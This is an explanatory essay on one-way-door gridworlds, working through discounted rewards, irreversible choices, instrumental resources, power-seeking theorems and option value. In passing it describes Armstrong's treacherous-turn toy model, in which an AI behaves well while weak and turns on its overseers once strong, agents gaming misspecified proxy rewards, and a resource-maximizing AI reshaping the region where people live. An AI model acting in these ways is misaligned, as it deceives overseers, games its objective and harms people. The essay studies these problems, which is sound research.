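# Gridworlds with one-way doors: what toy environments show about irreversible choices between goods

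## What a one-way-door gridworld is

A gridworld is a map of cells on which an agent, usually a computer program, moves one step at a time under fixed rules. The cells can hold walls, keys, boxes or things worth reaching. In a one-way-door gridworld, the agent can make some moves that no later sequence of moves will undo. Researchers in artificial intelligence build such maps to study irreversible choices in a setting small enough to work out by hand.

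A hallway of five cells is enough for most purposes. From the start cell, a door to the west leads to a room that holds good A, and a door to the east leads to an empty antechamber with two more doors, one to good B and one to good C. The agent receives a good's reward on the step it enters that room and on every step after. It can't go back through any door, so an agent in A stays there, while an agent in the antechamber can no longer reach A but can still reach either B or C. The agent can stand still only in a room with a good; in the start cell and the antechamber it must take a door.

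```
A  <---  start  --->  antechamber  --->  B
                           |
                           +---------->  C
```

### States, rewards and the best policy

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, the standard formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, describes it. An MDP has states, actions, rewards, and rules for moving between states, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the hallway, the states are the five cells. The actions are going through the doors, plus the single action of staying put in a room with a good. Each action has a certain outcome, so going west from the start always leads to A. The reward per step is 8 in A, 10 in B, 3 in C, and 0 in the antechamber.

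Rewards that continue forever add up to infinity unless later ones count for less. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step counts as 9. A constant reward r on every step, starting now, adds up to r/(1 − γ), so going west is worth 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80. Going east and on to B takes one step without reward first, so it is worth 0.9 × 10/(1 − 0.9) = 90, and east is the better choice. With γ = 0.5, west is worth 16 and east 10, so west is better. The better choice switches at γ = 0.8, where a reward of 10 one step later counts as 8.

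A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted reward from every state, including states the agent never visits. At γ = 0.5, the optimal policy is to go west from the start and to take B's door from the antechamber, although an agent that follows it never enters the antechamber. It is easiest to find such a policy by working backwards. At γ = 0.9, the antechamber is worth 100 because B is one door away. The start is then worth 90, the larger of 80 and 0.9 × 100. Sutton and Barto give the general rule for this step as the Bellman optimality equation, in which a state's value equals the largest available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state.

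An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* closely resembles the hallway. At a fork, going left gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and going right gives 0 and then 2. Both paths return the agent to the fork after two steps. Left is best at γ = 0, right is best at γ = 0.9, and the two tie at γ = 0.5. The arithmetic is much the same as in the hallway, but a mistake at the fork reduces the agent's reward only over two steps, after which it can choose again, while a mistake in the hallway reduces its reward at every step from then on.

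In the hallway, the state is just the agent's position, so the floor plan is also the graph of states. Each cell is a node, each door is an arrow, and each room with a good also has an arrow to itself. The calculations don't depend on whether A lies west or south, or on how large the rooms are.

This identity no longer holds once the agent can carry or change things, because a state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses a grid with one key and one locked door, where a state consists of the agent's position, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. Twenty open cells then allow up to eighty combinations, though the agent cannot reach all of them. Changes to these extra parts of the state can be irreversible. The mazes in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy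 Learning* (2021) are "one-way" in this sense, because an unlocked door never locks again and the agent cannot drop a key. Picking up a key is therefore a one-way door, even though the agent can walk back to the cell where the key lay.

### Goods and resources

A good is something the agent values for its own sake. A resource is something useful for getting goods, whether or not the agent also values it for its own sake. If B's door is locked and the start cell contains a key, the key is a resource for an agent with the rewards above. The same key is worthless to an agent whose only good is A. The antechamber shows the distinction without a key, since its reward is 0 but its value is 100.

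Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, express the difference as one between a state's reward and its value, which includes the rewards that the state leads to. They show how much can go wrong when a designer confuses the two, using an example with three states. The "common state" gives a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it usually has to wait a long time. It leads to an "instrumental goal", which gives a reward of −1 per step, and then to a "terminal goal", which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. The best policy keeps moving through the states. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a modest reward of its own, M/20. An agent that maximizes this faulty reward stays at the instrumental goal, because M/20 on every step adds up to more than M once after each long wait. Its true reward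 is then −1 per step, the worst possible result.

The confusion does less harm in the hallway. If the agent can stand still in the antechamber and gets a reward for each step it spends there, it still leaves for B as long as that reward is below 10, because B keeps giving reward after the agent reaches it. The harm therefore depends on the map, particularly on whether the agent can keep a good after reaching it. To avoid the problem, Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program for winning and never for taking pieces, because it may otherwise find a way to take pieces but lose the game.

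### One-way doors and expensive ones

In ordinary speech, "one-way door" has a broader meaning than it does here. Jeff Bezos used the phrase in a letter to investors for decisions that are "irreversible or nearly irreversible", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016). *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses a similarly broad definition in classifying the actions of language-model agents. It counts an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if the compensation costs too much.

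For working out what an agent should do, it is better to separate moves that are impossible to undo from moves that are not worth undoing. Whether a move can be undone depends only on the map, but whether it is worth undoing also depends on the agent's goal. Suppose the door from A does open from inside, at a penalty, and leads back to the start. An agent has entered A by mistake, with γ = 0.9 and the rewards as before. Staying is worth 80. Leaving means taking the penalty, walking through the antechamber and reaching B on the third step, which is worth 81 minus the penalty, so the agent leaves only if the penalty is below 1. If A gave a reward of 1 per step instead of 8, staying would be worth 10 and the agent would accept a penalty of up to 71. A penalty of 5 would therefore keep the first agent in A, just as a wall would, but the second agent would leave.

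Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, define an action as reversible within a budget if the agent can undo every possible result of it for no more than that amount. They illustrate this with a shopping program for which every action costs 1, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. Undoing an attempt to add an item to the cart costs 1. Getting back to a full cart after placing an order costs 3 if the item has not shipped and 12 if it has, provided all goes well. But the item can sell out before the program adds it again, and then the search starts over. If every possible result of a repeated action eventually occurs, the program will get back to a full cart, so the order is not a one-way door in the strict sense, but no finite budget covers the worst case.

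A transition is not a one-way door just because no single move reverses it. In Sutton and Barto's gridworld, every action from one special cell gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent four rows down. The agent can't return in one move, but it can by going north four times. At γ = 0.9, the best policy repeats this five-step round trip forever, which gives the cell a value of 10/(1 − 0.9⁵), or about 24.4.

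Whether a move counts as reversible can depend on whether the agent must restore the whole state or only part of it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a grid in which a box blocks the way to the goal. On the short route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. On a longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can later push it back. Leike and colleagues treat the push to the right as reversible. But *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. The box is back in place, but the agent can't restore the exact starting state on either route. This problem does not arise in the hallway, where the agent's position is the whole state.

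### Where these maps come from

Gridworlds are standard teaching examples in reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto use a five-by-five grid, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use a three-by-four grid in their AI textbook. Hahsler works through the three-by-four grid in code for students in *MDP*. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still uses a five-by-five grid to explain how values are calculated.

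Gridworlds were later used in arguments about AI risk. In September 2015, according to *AI Risk Demos*, Stuart Armstrong described a toy model of the problem of controlling an AI, on a five-by-seven grid with six movable blocks. In *a toy model of the treacherous turn*, Armstrong explained that the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn had suggested such models so that people could examine the common arguments about AI without loaded words such as "autonomy" and "consciousness". The treacherous turn is a scenario in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its overseers once it is strong. In Armstrong's model, an agent collects hearts, and a shopkeeper who controls a heart-making machine wants crystals. Hearts are the agent's good, and crystals are only a means of getting the shopkeeper to run the machine. Armstrong also placed agents with different and even opposite goals on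 a grid to compare which tools each would pick up.

These models were mostly arguments presented as maps. In 2017, Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built a suite of gridworlds to test learning programs. They chose grids because a simple map makes the learning problem easy and leaves few other explanations for a failure. They also reasoned that a program that behaves unsafely on a ten-by-ten grid is unlikely to behave safely in a harder environment. Each environment has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want. In the box grid, the reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly, while the performance function also deducts 5 points for a box left against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner.

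The hallway adapts a graph that the AI researcher Alex Turner published in 2019. In Turner's graph, one arrow leads from the start to candy and another to a waiting state, which has arrows to chocolate and to a hug. The waiting state can have its own reward, but the hallway's antechamber has none, which keeps the sums shorter. Turner also calculated what would be best across a range of goals instead of choosing one.

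### What researchers ask of such maps

Researchers have used these maps to study which intermediate steps a goal requires. An agent whose goal is B has to pass through the antechamber, and if B's door is locked, it has to fetch the key first, though neither step is part of its goal.

Researchers have also used these gridworlds to measure the value of keeping an option open. An agent in the antechamber can still reach both B and C, but if it already knows that B gives a reward of 10 and C gives 3, it gains nothing from having C available, since it will never go there. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that, in general, the chance to switch later improves a branching plan only if, before the irreversible outcome, the agent observes something that changes which continuation is best.

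Early moves can also fix the outcome. After one step west, the agent would still be in A even if B's reward rose from 10 to 1,000. Its final position shows only which door it took first, which isn't enough to conclude that it prefers A.

The evidence on these questions comes from both calculation and experiment. The result of a calculation on the hallway is certain once the map, the rewards and γ are given, and a theorem extends that certainty to a whole class of maps. However, both usually describe an optimal agent, and Sutton and Barto call optimality an ideal that learning programs can only approximate. Experiments show what particular programs or people do on the maps that someone chose. Their behaviour can differ from the optimal agent's even on a very small grid. In Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017), *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, both of the learning programs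 that DeepMind tested took irreversible actions in the box grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's moves with the optimal policy on grids with keys. When the model strayed from the shortest path on a grid with no door, it usually moved towards a key that opened nothing.

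## Calculation with one known goal: means, keys and trade-offs between resources

An agent that knows its map and its goal can choose a door by arithmetic alone. From here on, the hallway's rewards lie between 0 and 1 to make goals easier to compare. A gives 0.6 a step, B gives 0.8, C gives 0.3, and the antechamber still gives nothing.

### The hallway from back to front

The calculation again starts in the far rooms, where B is worth 0.8/(1 − γ), A 0.6/(1 − γ) and C 0.3/(1 − γ). An agent in the antechamber takes the better of its two doors, so the antechamber is also worth 0.8/(1 − γ). From the start, B is one unrewarded step further away than A, so going east is worth γ × 0.8/(1 − γ) and going west is worth 0.6/(1 − γ). The common factor cancels, and east is optimal exactly when 0.8γ exceeds 0.6, or γ exceeds 0.75.

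Comparing the agent's losses and gains gives the same threshold. By going east, it loses 0.6 on the first step and gains 0.2 on every later one. The discounted gains add up to 0.2γ/(1 − γ), which equals 0.6 when γ is 0.75. The agent has to be more patient if the corridor is longer. With two empty rooms before B instead of one, the condition becomes 0.8γ² > 0.6, so γ has to exceed about 0.87.

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the general result behind this calculation, a set of equations, one for each state, with a single solution. They also rely on Richard Bellman's proof that some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. An agent in the hallway therefore gains nothing by choosing at random at the start or by remembering how it reached the antechamber.

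One backward pass is enough here because the only loops keep the agent in a room with a good. If the agent can walk in circles, there is no last room to start from. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* instead uses the Bellman equation as an update rule, repeatedly recomputing the value of every state from the current estimates for its neighbours. Suppose the estimates in the hallway all start at zero, with γ = 0.9. West has the higher estimate for the first four rounds, and east overtakes it in the fifth, by 2.48 to 2.46. West leads early because the estimates after n rounds are the correct values for an agent with only n steps left, and an agent with four steps left should settle for A.

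### Where the antechamber's value comes from

At γ = 0.9, A is worth 6, B 8 and C 3. The antechamber is worth 8 and the start 7.2. All of the antechamber's value comes from B. Raising B's reward by 0.1 raises the antechamber's value by 1, while the same increase in C's reward leaves it unchanged.

What such a room is worth to the agent depends on where else the agent can go. If someone bricks up the east door, an agent at the start goes to A instead and loses 1.2, rather than 8 or even 7.2. With γ below 0.75 it would lose nothing, since it was going to A anyway.

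Bricking up C's door instead changes neither the plan nor its value, because the antechamber was worth the larger of 8 and 3 and is still worth 8. Adding a hundred doors to goods worth less than B, or a second room exactly as good as B, would not change them either. If B's door is bricked up, however, going east is worth only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the agent goes west and the value of the start falls from 7.2 to 6. An agent that knows its goal and its map values only the option it is going to take.

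Economists have studied the same question as a choice between menus. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who first picks a set of options and later picks one item from it. If the person has a fixed and known ranking of the items, a set is exactly as good as its best member, so a menu of B and C is no better than a menu of B alone. Kreps allows for people who strictly prefer the combined menu to either part, and shows that their choices look like those of someone uncertain about their own future tastes. An agent that would pay to keep C's door open must therefore have some uncertainty, or be making a mistake. (What the open door is worth under uncertainty is a separate calculation.)

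At γ = 0.9, the agent would walk east even if C did not exist. An observer who sees it walk into a room with two open doors can easily mistake this for keeping its options open.

### One key and two locks

Suppose both doors of the antechamber are locked and the agent carries one key, which stays in whichever lock it opens. Without a key, an agent in the antechamber stays there forever with no reward. Using the key now has an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative the agent gives up. The opportunity cost is 3 for opening B, which brings 8, and 8 for opening C, which brings 3.

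In the antechamber the key is worth 8, not 11, because the agent can't use it for both purposes. At the start it is worth only 1.2, the difference between 7.2 with the key and the 6 that A offers without one. The key is worth more in the antechamber because the agent has gone through a one-way door and can no longer choose A. A second key would be worth nothing in either cell, because an agent that has entered B can never come back to use it.

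So far the agent has started with the key. Suppose instead that the key lies in an alcove off the start cell, so fetching it adds steps to the journey. If it adds one step, going to B is worth 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48, which is still more than the 6 for A. If it adds two, going to B is worth 5.83, and the agent should leave the key where it is. In general, fetching a key that adds k steps is worthwhile only if 0.8γᵏ⁺¹ exceeds 0.6. It is never worthwhile if the key fits only C's lock, since C is worth less than A even with no delay.

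In the case with two extra steps, the key raises the agent's chance of reaching B from 0 to 1, but the agent still leaves it in the alcove because A is also worth something to it and is close. This illustrates a distinction that Thorstad (2026) insists on in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. A resource can raise an agent's chance of reaching a goal without the agent pursuing that resource. Thorstad remarks that money would serve many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

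The agent's starting position also matters. An agent that starts in the alcove should pick up the key and go to B, which is worth 6.48 from there, compared with 5.4 for A. An agent with the same goal and γ that begins in the start cell should ignore the key. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* uses a different map to show that there can be no general theorem that agents seek out whichever future states hold the most resources, because the best course depends on where they start.

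### A budget of steps

A fixed budget of steps makes time scarce abruptly rather than gradually, as discounting does, so the trade-offs are easier to see. This calculation assumes that every door opens both ways without a key, that each good gives its reward only on the first visit, and that there is no discount. The best the agent can do from the start is then as follows.

| Steps available | Best plan | Total reward |
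|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.6 |
| 2 | B | 0.8 |
| 3 | B | 0.8 |
| 4 | A, then B | 1.4 |
| 5 | A, then B | 1.4 |
| 6 | A, then B, then C | 1.7 |

With two or three steps, the agent can't collect both A and B. It forgoes the 0.6 from A if it goes east and the 0.8 from B if it goes west. With four steps it can collect both, but only if it takes A first, because going to B and then back to A takes five. A wrong first step can therefore make a good permanently unreachable when steps are limited, even if the doors open both ways.

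The value of an extra step varies. The second adds 0.2, the third nothing, the fourth 0.6, the fifth nothing and the sixth 0.3. If the agent has two steps and there is a battery one cell north of the start, walking there and back uses up both steps, so the agent returns with only what the battery gave it. A three-step battery leaves it with one more step than before but no more reward, so the trip achieves nothing and would be a mistake if it carried any penalty. A four-step battery raises the total reward from 0.8 to 1.4. Steps are about as general as a resource can be, since every good on the map takes steps to reach, but gathering more of them is still sometimes pointless.

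### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to prove a more general result. They wanted to formalize the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that highly capable systems would tend to gather resources whatever their final goals were.

The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every time step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. No resource can be in two regions at once, and the actions possible in a region depend on the resources the agent has put there. Actions can consume, return or produce resources. The agent assigns a utility to each region's state, adds these up, and picks the plan whose final state has the highest total.

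The theorems depend on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that returns all the resources it uses and at some point produces new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. The example is looser than the definition, which requires the agent to get its resources back at every step.

If the agent does not care what state a region ends up in, and the region offers a cheap lunch that doesn't compete with the agent's plans elsewhere, then at least one optimal plan takes the lunch. Other optimal plans may leave the region alone. A stronger theorem shows that every optimal plan extracts resources from the region if those resources also make possible a better outcome elsewhere than any the agent could achieve without them. This is because a plan that extracts nothing there can do no better than the best outcome available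 without those resources, which by assumption the agent can beat. A third theorem extends this result to an agent that does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

The theorem only appears to conflict with the example of the key in the alcove, because gathering takes no time away from anything else in the theorem's model. The agent acts in all regions at once, and a history is worth only what its last state is worth. By the theorem's logic, the agent should fetch the key however long the walk is, since it has no interest in the alcove for its own sake and the key makes possible a better final state, B instead of A. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates the model with utility added up over time, which the original does not do. If steps were among the resources, every walk would use up some that it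 did not give back, so a grid would have no cheap lunches and the theorems would not apply to it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also work through a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which different uses of energy do compete. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. It can spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy, but this is a one-way door because the bit permanently becomes X.

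Suppose three regions have weights 1, 2 and 3, and each has one usable bit: a 1 in the region of weight 1, and a 0 in the other two. To set the bit in the most important region to 1, the agent needs energy, which it can get by burning one of the other bits. Burning the 0 in the middle region keeps the existing 1 and gives a total of 4. Burning the 1 in the least important region gives only 3. The middle bit is the better one to burn, even though that region matters more, because the loss depends on what the bit would otherwise have contributed. An unset bit contributes nothing if there is no spare energy to set it.

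If one region has a weight of zero and there are enough 0s elsewhere to set to 1, every optimal plan burns all of that region's bits or all but one. In a region with a positive weight, the agent burns bits or sets them to 1 until at most one 0 remains. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this to illustrate what a powerful AI system would do to the part of the universe where people live.

Thorstad finds the theorems plausible but not surprising, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves say the mathematics is not difficult. Thorstad adds that someone has to choose the weights. If designers give the human region a large weight, resources will flow into it from elsewhere. That seems to answer the worry about draining the region, but not the worry about reshaping it, because a heavily weighted region fills with 1s, which helps the people living there only if they want 1s.

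Turner made a different objection, that the argument assumes goals depend on resources without explaining what a resource is or why a goal must depend on one. This isn't quite accurate if taken literally, because utility in the model depends on the states of regions, not on the resources the agent holds. But the stronger theorem does need the resources to make a better outcome possible, and the model doesn't show how many goals meet that condition. It fails, for example, if the agent wants only A and A's door is unlocked. Turner's own approach starts from states and actions alone, without a separate category of resources. Thorstad notes that most later theorems have followed this approach.

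### A reward for the means

In all these calculations, the means had no reward of their own. Marklund and colleagues give a three-state example in which the reward is 0 at the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and M at the terminal goal. Performance is the average reward per step over the long run, without discounting. The example shows how little reward a designer must add at the instrumental goal to keep the agent there permanently.

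Let ε be the chance, on each step, that an agent trying to leave the common state succeeds. The average wait is then 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000, a full round of the three states takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them spent waiting. The agent earns 999 per round, or about 9.8 per step, which is the best possible result.

The mistaken proxy, which is the reward function the agent actually maximizes, gives a reward of M/20, here 50, at the instrumental goal. A full round earns 1,050, or about 10.3 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 50 per step, so the agent stays there forever. The reward at the terminal goal is still twenty times as large, but the agent can collect it only once every 102 steps.

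A proxy reward of 50 is far more than is needed to trap the agent. If p is the proxy reward at the instrumental goal, staying beats going round when p > (M + p)/(1/ε + 2), which simplifies to p > εM/(1 + ε), the threshold that Marklund and colleagues derive in their extended version. In the example it is about 9.9, roughly a hundredth of M. A proxy of M/20 traps the agent only if ε is below 1/19, which means an average wait of more than 19 steps. With an average wait of ten steps, going round earns 87.5 per step by the proxy, more than the 50 from staying, so the agent behaves as the designer intended.

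Their main theorem covers proxies that, up to a change of scale, blend the true reward with the value of each state. However small the share of value in the blend, the agent ends up with −1 per step once M is large enough and ε is small enough. For a share of one tenth, the proof requires M above 900 and ε below 1/30, and the example meets both conditions. A tenth is enough because the value of the instrumental goal is about 979 above that of the common state, and a tenth of that difference is nearly ten times the threshold.

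A designer might produce such a proxy by accident. Designers often build a reward function by asking people which of two short stretches of behaviour they prefer. The learning method assumes that people judge only the rewards within each stretch, but they may also judge what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, and the method learns from unlimited comparisons between single moves, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. With this reward, the agent gets stuck at the instrumental goal whenever M is above about 2.3, even if waits are short enough that it leaves the common state half the time.

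They name two properties that make an environment vulnerable. It has high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often, and high-value states that the agent can visit often but whose own reward is well below average. The hallway lacks the first property because the agent can keep collecting B's reward. It would have that property if B gave a reward of 0.8 once and then nothing. Suppose also that C's door is sealed, that the agent can stand still in the antechamber, and that the designer rewards it for each step there. At γ = 0.9, any reward above 0.08 per step would keep the agent in the antechamber forever.

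A similar thing happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must use a ladder to get a key and finish the level, after which the game ends and there is nothing more to earn. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on the game with a reward function learned from human judgements. One agent climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there. The proxy reward was high as the agent climbed, which suggests that the learned function reflected value rather than reward. This is only one case, and the theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to later work, and they doubt that learned rewards in practice are ever an exact blend of reward and value.

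Designers often have good reason to reward the means, because an agent rewarded only at the end can take very long to learn. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add such rewards without changing which policies are best. In the three-state example, the designer could add a reward of 50 when the agent reaches the instrumental goal and subtract 50 when it leaves. These changes cancel over each round, and an agent that stays put collects 50 once and then −1 on every step.

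## Calculation under uncertainty: what an open door is worth

C's open door is worth nothing to an agent that knows the reward in every room. Now suppose that either B or C, with equal probability, gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0, while A still gives 0.6 for certain. Each value below is the constant reward per step, starting now, that would be worth the same. At γ = 0.9, this is the earlier total divided by ten, so A is worth 0.6 instead of 6.

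If a sign in the antechamber shows which room has the reward, an agent that goes east always reaches it, one step later than it would have reached A. Going east is then worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Without a sign, the agent guesses right half the time, so going east is worth 0.45. The agent should go east if there is a sign and west if there isn't, although the sign has no effect on the rewards or the doors.

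### What the sign is worth

The sign is worth 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 to an agent that will go east anyway. It is worth only 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 to an agent at the start that can still take either door, because without the sign that agent would go west and get 0.6. Only the second value depends on what A gives.

| Reward in A | Best door without the sign | Best door with the sign | Value of the sign, given east | Value of the sign, free choice |
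|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | East (0.45) | East (0.9) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | West (0.6) | East (0.9) | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | West (0.95) | West (0.95) | 0.45 | 0 |

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) uses the term "option value" for the conditional figure, here 0.45, and shows that it is never smaller than the value of the same information to someone with a free choice. In the last row it is positive even though the agent should ignore the sign and go west. A positive option value therefore does not by itself justify going east. Going east is justified only if the option value plus the 0.45 that the agent would get by guessing exceeds A.

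The gap between the two figures matters if the agent has to pay for the information. At the start, it should pay at most 0.3 for a guarantee that the sign will be there. Once it is in the antechamber and can no longer reach A, it should pay up to 0.5, the difference between a certain 1 and the expected value of a guess. An agent that foresees having to pay 0.5 expects only 0.45 from going east, so it goes west and the sign's owner makes no sale.

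### The expected maximum and the maximum expectation

Let b and c be the uncertain rewards in B and C, and let E stand for the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that gets no news has to pick one door for all outcomes, so the best it can do is the larger of the two averages, max(E[b], E[c]). An agent that gets the news first picks the better door in each outcome, and averages E[max(b, c)]. Seen from the start, one step earlier, the difference is

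option value = γ × (E[max(b, c)] − max(E[b], E[c])).

With the rewards above, the option value is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45. It can never be negative, because the larger reward is at least b and at least c in every outcome, so its average is at least as large as either average. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gets the same result from Jensen's inequality, a general theorem about averages of convex functions. The option value is zero if one door is at least as good as the other in every possible outcome, as when B gave 0.8 and C 0.3. People in experiments sometimes pay to keep the worse door open even in such cases.

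The value of the sign depends on how the two rewards are correlated. If each room independently has an even chance of giving 1 or 0, at least one of them gives 1 in three cases out of four. Going east with the sign is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, which still beats A, but the option value falls to 0.225. If both rooms always give the same reward, either 1 or 0, the sign is worth nothing. Each room taken alone has the same odds in all three versions, so the sign's value comes from uncertainty about which room is better.

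Uneven odds lower the value too. If exactly one room gives 1 and the agent is already 80 per cent sure that it is B, the agent would go east without any sign. Guessing is worth 0.72, and the sign adds only 0.18.

### From wild land to widget factories

Economists worked out the formula in arguments about conservation. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) begins with a complaint by the economist Allen Kneese that studies of pollution damage treated matters of chance as certain. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

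In Fisher and Hanemann's two-period version, a planner decides whether to develop a tract of wild land now, and decides again later if the land is still wild. Development is irreversible, and the planner does not learn the future benefits until the second period. A planner who replaces those benefits with their averages uses the maximum expectation and will develop too readily. Fisher admits that he and generations of other analysts made this substitution. A planner who foresees the learning uses the expected maximum, and the difference favours leaving the land wild for now.

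The land differs from the hallway in that a planner who waits can still develop later, while an agent that goes east gives up A for good and gets only the choice between B and C.

Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the size of the effect with a wild relative of corn that botanists found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike farmed corn, the plant is perennial, so a successful hybrid would save farmers from replanting every year. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, had put the possible saving in the United States at about $4 billion a year, a figure they called highly conjectural. In their partly hypothetical calculation, Fisher and Hanemann give preservation only a 25 per cent chance of any benefit and development a 90 per cent chance. The expected future benefit is $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development. A planner who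 looked only at these averages would plan to develop the land by the second period. The option value is still $0.328 billion, because in some outcomes the corn turns out to be worth more than the development. Developing now is right only if its first-period benefit exceeds that of preservation by at least this amount.

Arrow and Fisher called their concept "quasi-option value" because economists already used "option value" for a quantity that depends on risk aversion and can be negative. Quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion. The agent in the hallway cares only about its average discounted reward, and the sign is still worth 0.45.

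Firms face the same problem when they build factories. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, treat the chance to invest like a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A standard example is a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Siddiqui's teaching version in *TIØ 1* (2011) has a factory that costs $1,600, an interest rate of 10 per cent, and a widget that sells for $200 now. Next year the price moves to $300 or $100, with equal odds, and stays there. Building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $773, so the option to delay is worth $173. A firm that can wait could pay up to $1,980 for the factory and be no worse off than one that must build now, at $1,600, or never.

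Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that Dixit and Pindyck's figure differs from Arrow and Fisher's, although Fisher had argued that the two are the same. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains the difference in more detail. In the factory example, a firm that waited a year but learned nothing would still build, and would expect $545. Given that the firm waits, the news is therefore worth about $227, which is Arrow and Fisher's quantity. The delay costs about $55, and subtracting it leaves Dixit and Pindyck's $173. In the hallway, Arrow and Fisher's figure is 0.45 and Dixit and Pindyck's is 0.3. Dixit and Pindyck's figure is easier to use for a decision, since the firm should wait whenever it is above zero. Traeger prefers Arrow and Fisher's for separating what the firm gains by learning from what it loses by waiting.

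Kreps's work on menus leads to the same formula from the opposite direction, since Arrow and Fisher take the uncertainty as given and Kreps infers it from a person's choices. If the person's preferences meet a few conditions of consistency, the person ranks menus as if adding up, over several possible future tastes, the value of the best item for each taste. The choices do not reveal how likely the person thinks each taste is, because doubling a taste's probability and halving the strength of its preferences leaves every menu's value unchanged. (Turner's measure of a state's power is also an expected maximum, taken over an agent's possible goals.)

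### News in time, and news that matters

OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis notes that uncertainty and irreversibility change the usual decision rule only if there is also an opportunity to learn more. Moving the sign around the hallway shows what kind of opportunity is needed.

A sign is useful only if the agent reads it before going through the door that the information bears on. A sign inside room B is worth nothing, because the agent reads it after committing itself. Moving the sign from the antechamber to the start can make it worth more. When B and C always give the same reward, either 1 or 0, a sign in the antechamber is useless, because A is already out of reach and the agent has no reason to prefer B to C. With the sign at the start, the agent goes east if the reward is 1 and west if it is 0. It then averages 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, which is 0.15 more than it would get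 from A without the sign.

To be worth anything, the sign must also be able to change the agent's choice. If B gives either 0.6 or 1 and C gives 0.3, the agent enters B whatever the sign shows, even though B's two possible rewards differ by 0.4. An unreliable sign may also fail to change the choice between east and west. If the sign points to the right room with probability q, an agent that follows it gets 0.9q by going east, which beats A only if q is above two thirds. A sign that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth 0.09 to an agent that is going east anyway, but nothing to an agent at the start, which should still go west.

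*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* proves these two conditions for a planning program that imagines several futures for each plan. At a branch point, the program sorts these futures into two groups by what the agent would see there. Each group can then keep the original plan or switch to an alternative. Because the program tries to minimize the time to a goal, the inequality is reversed, and picking the faster plan for each group never takes longer, on average, than picking one plan for both. The average times are equal if the same plan is best for both groups. Under idealized conditions, they are also equal if by the branch point every future has either ended in disaster or reached one common state.

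The paper's example has two doors, one of them locked at random, and measures time in blocks of five actions. Reaching the goal through the unlocked door takes ten blocks, and trying the locked door first adds eight, so guessing takes 14 on average. A switch that shows which door is locked is a two-block detour, which brings the total to 12. Knowing which door is locked saves four blocks on average, so it is worth a detour of up to four. If a wrong guess instead left the agent stuck until the end of a 50-block episode, guessing would take 30 blocks on average, and a detour of nearly 20 would be worth making.

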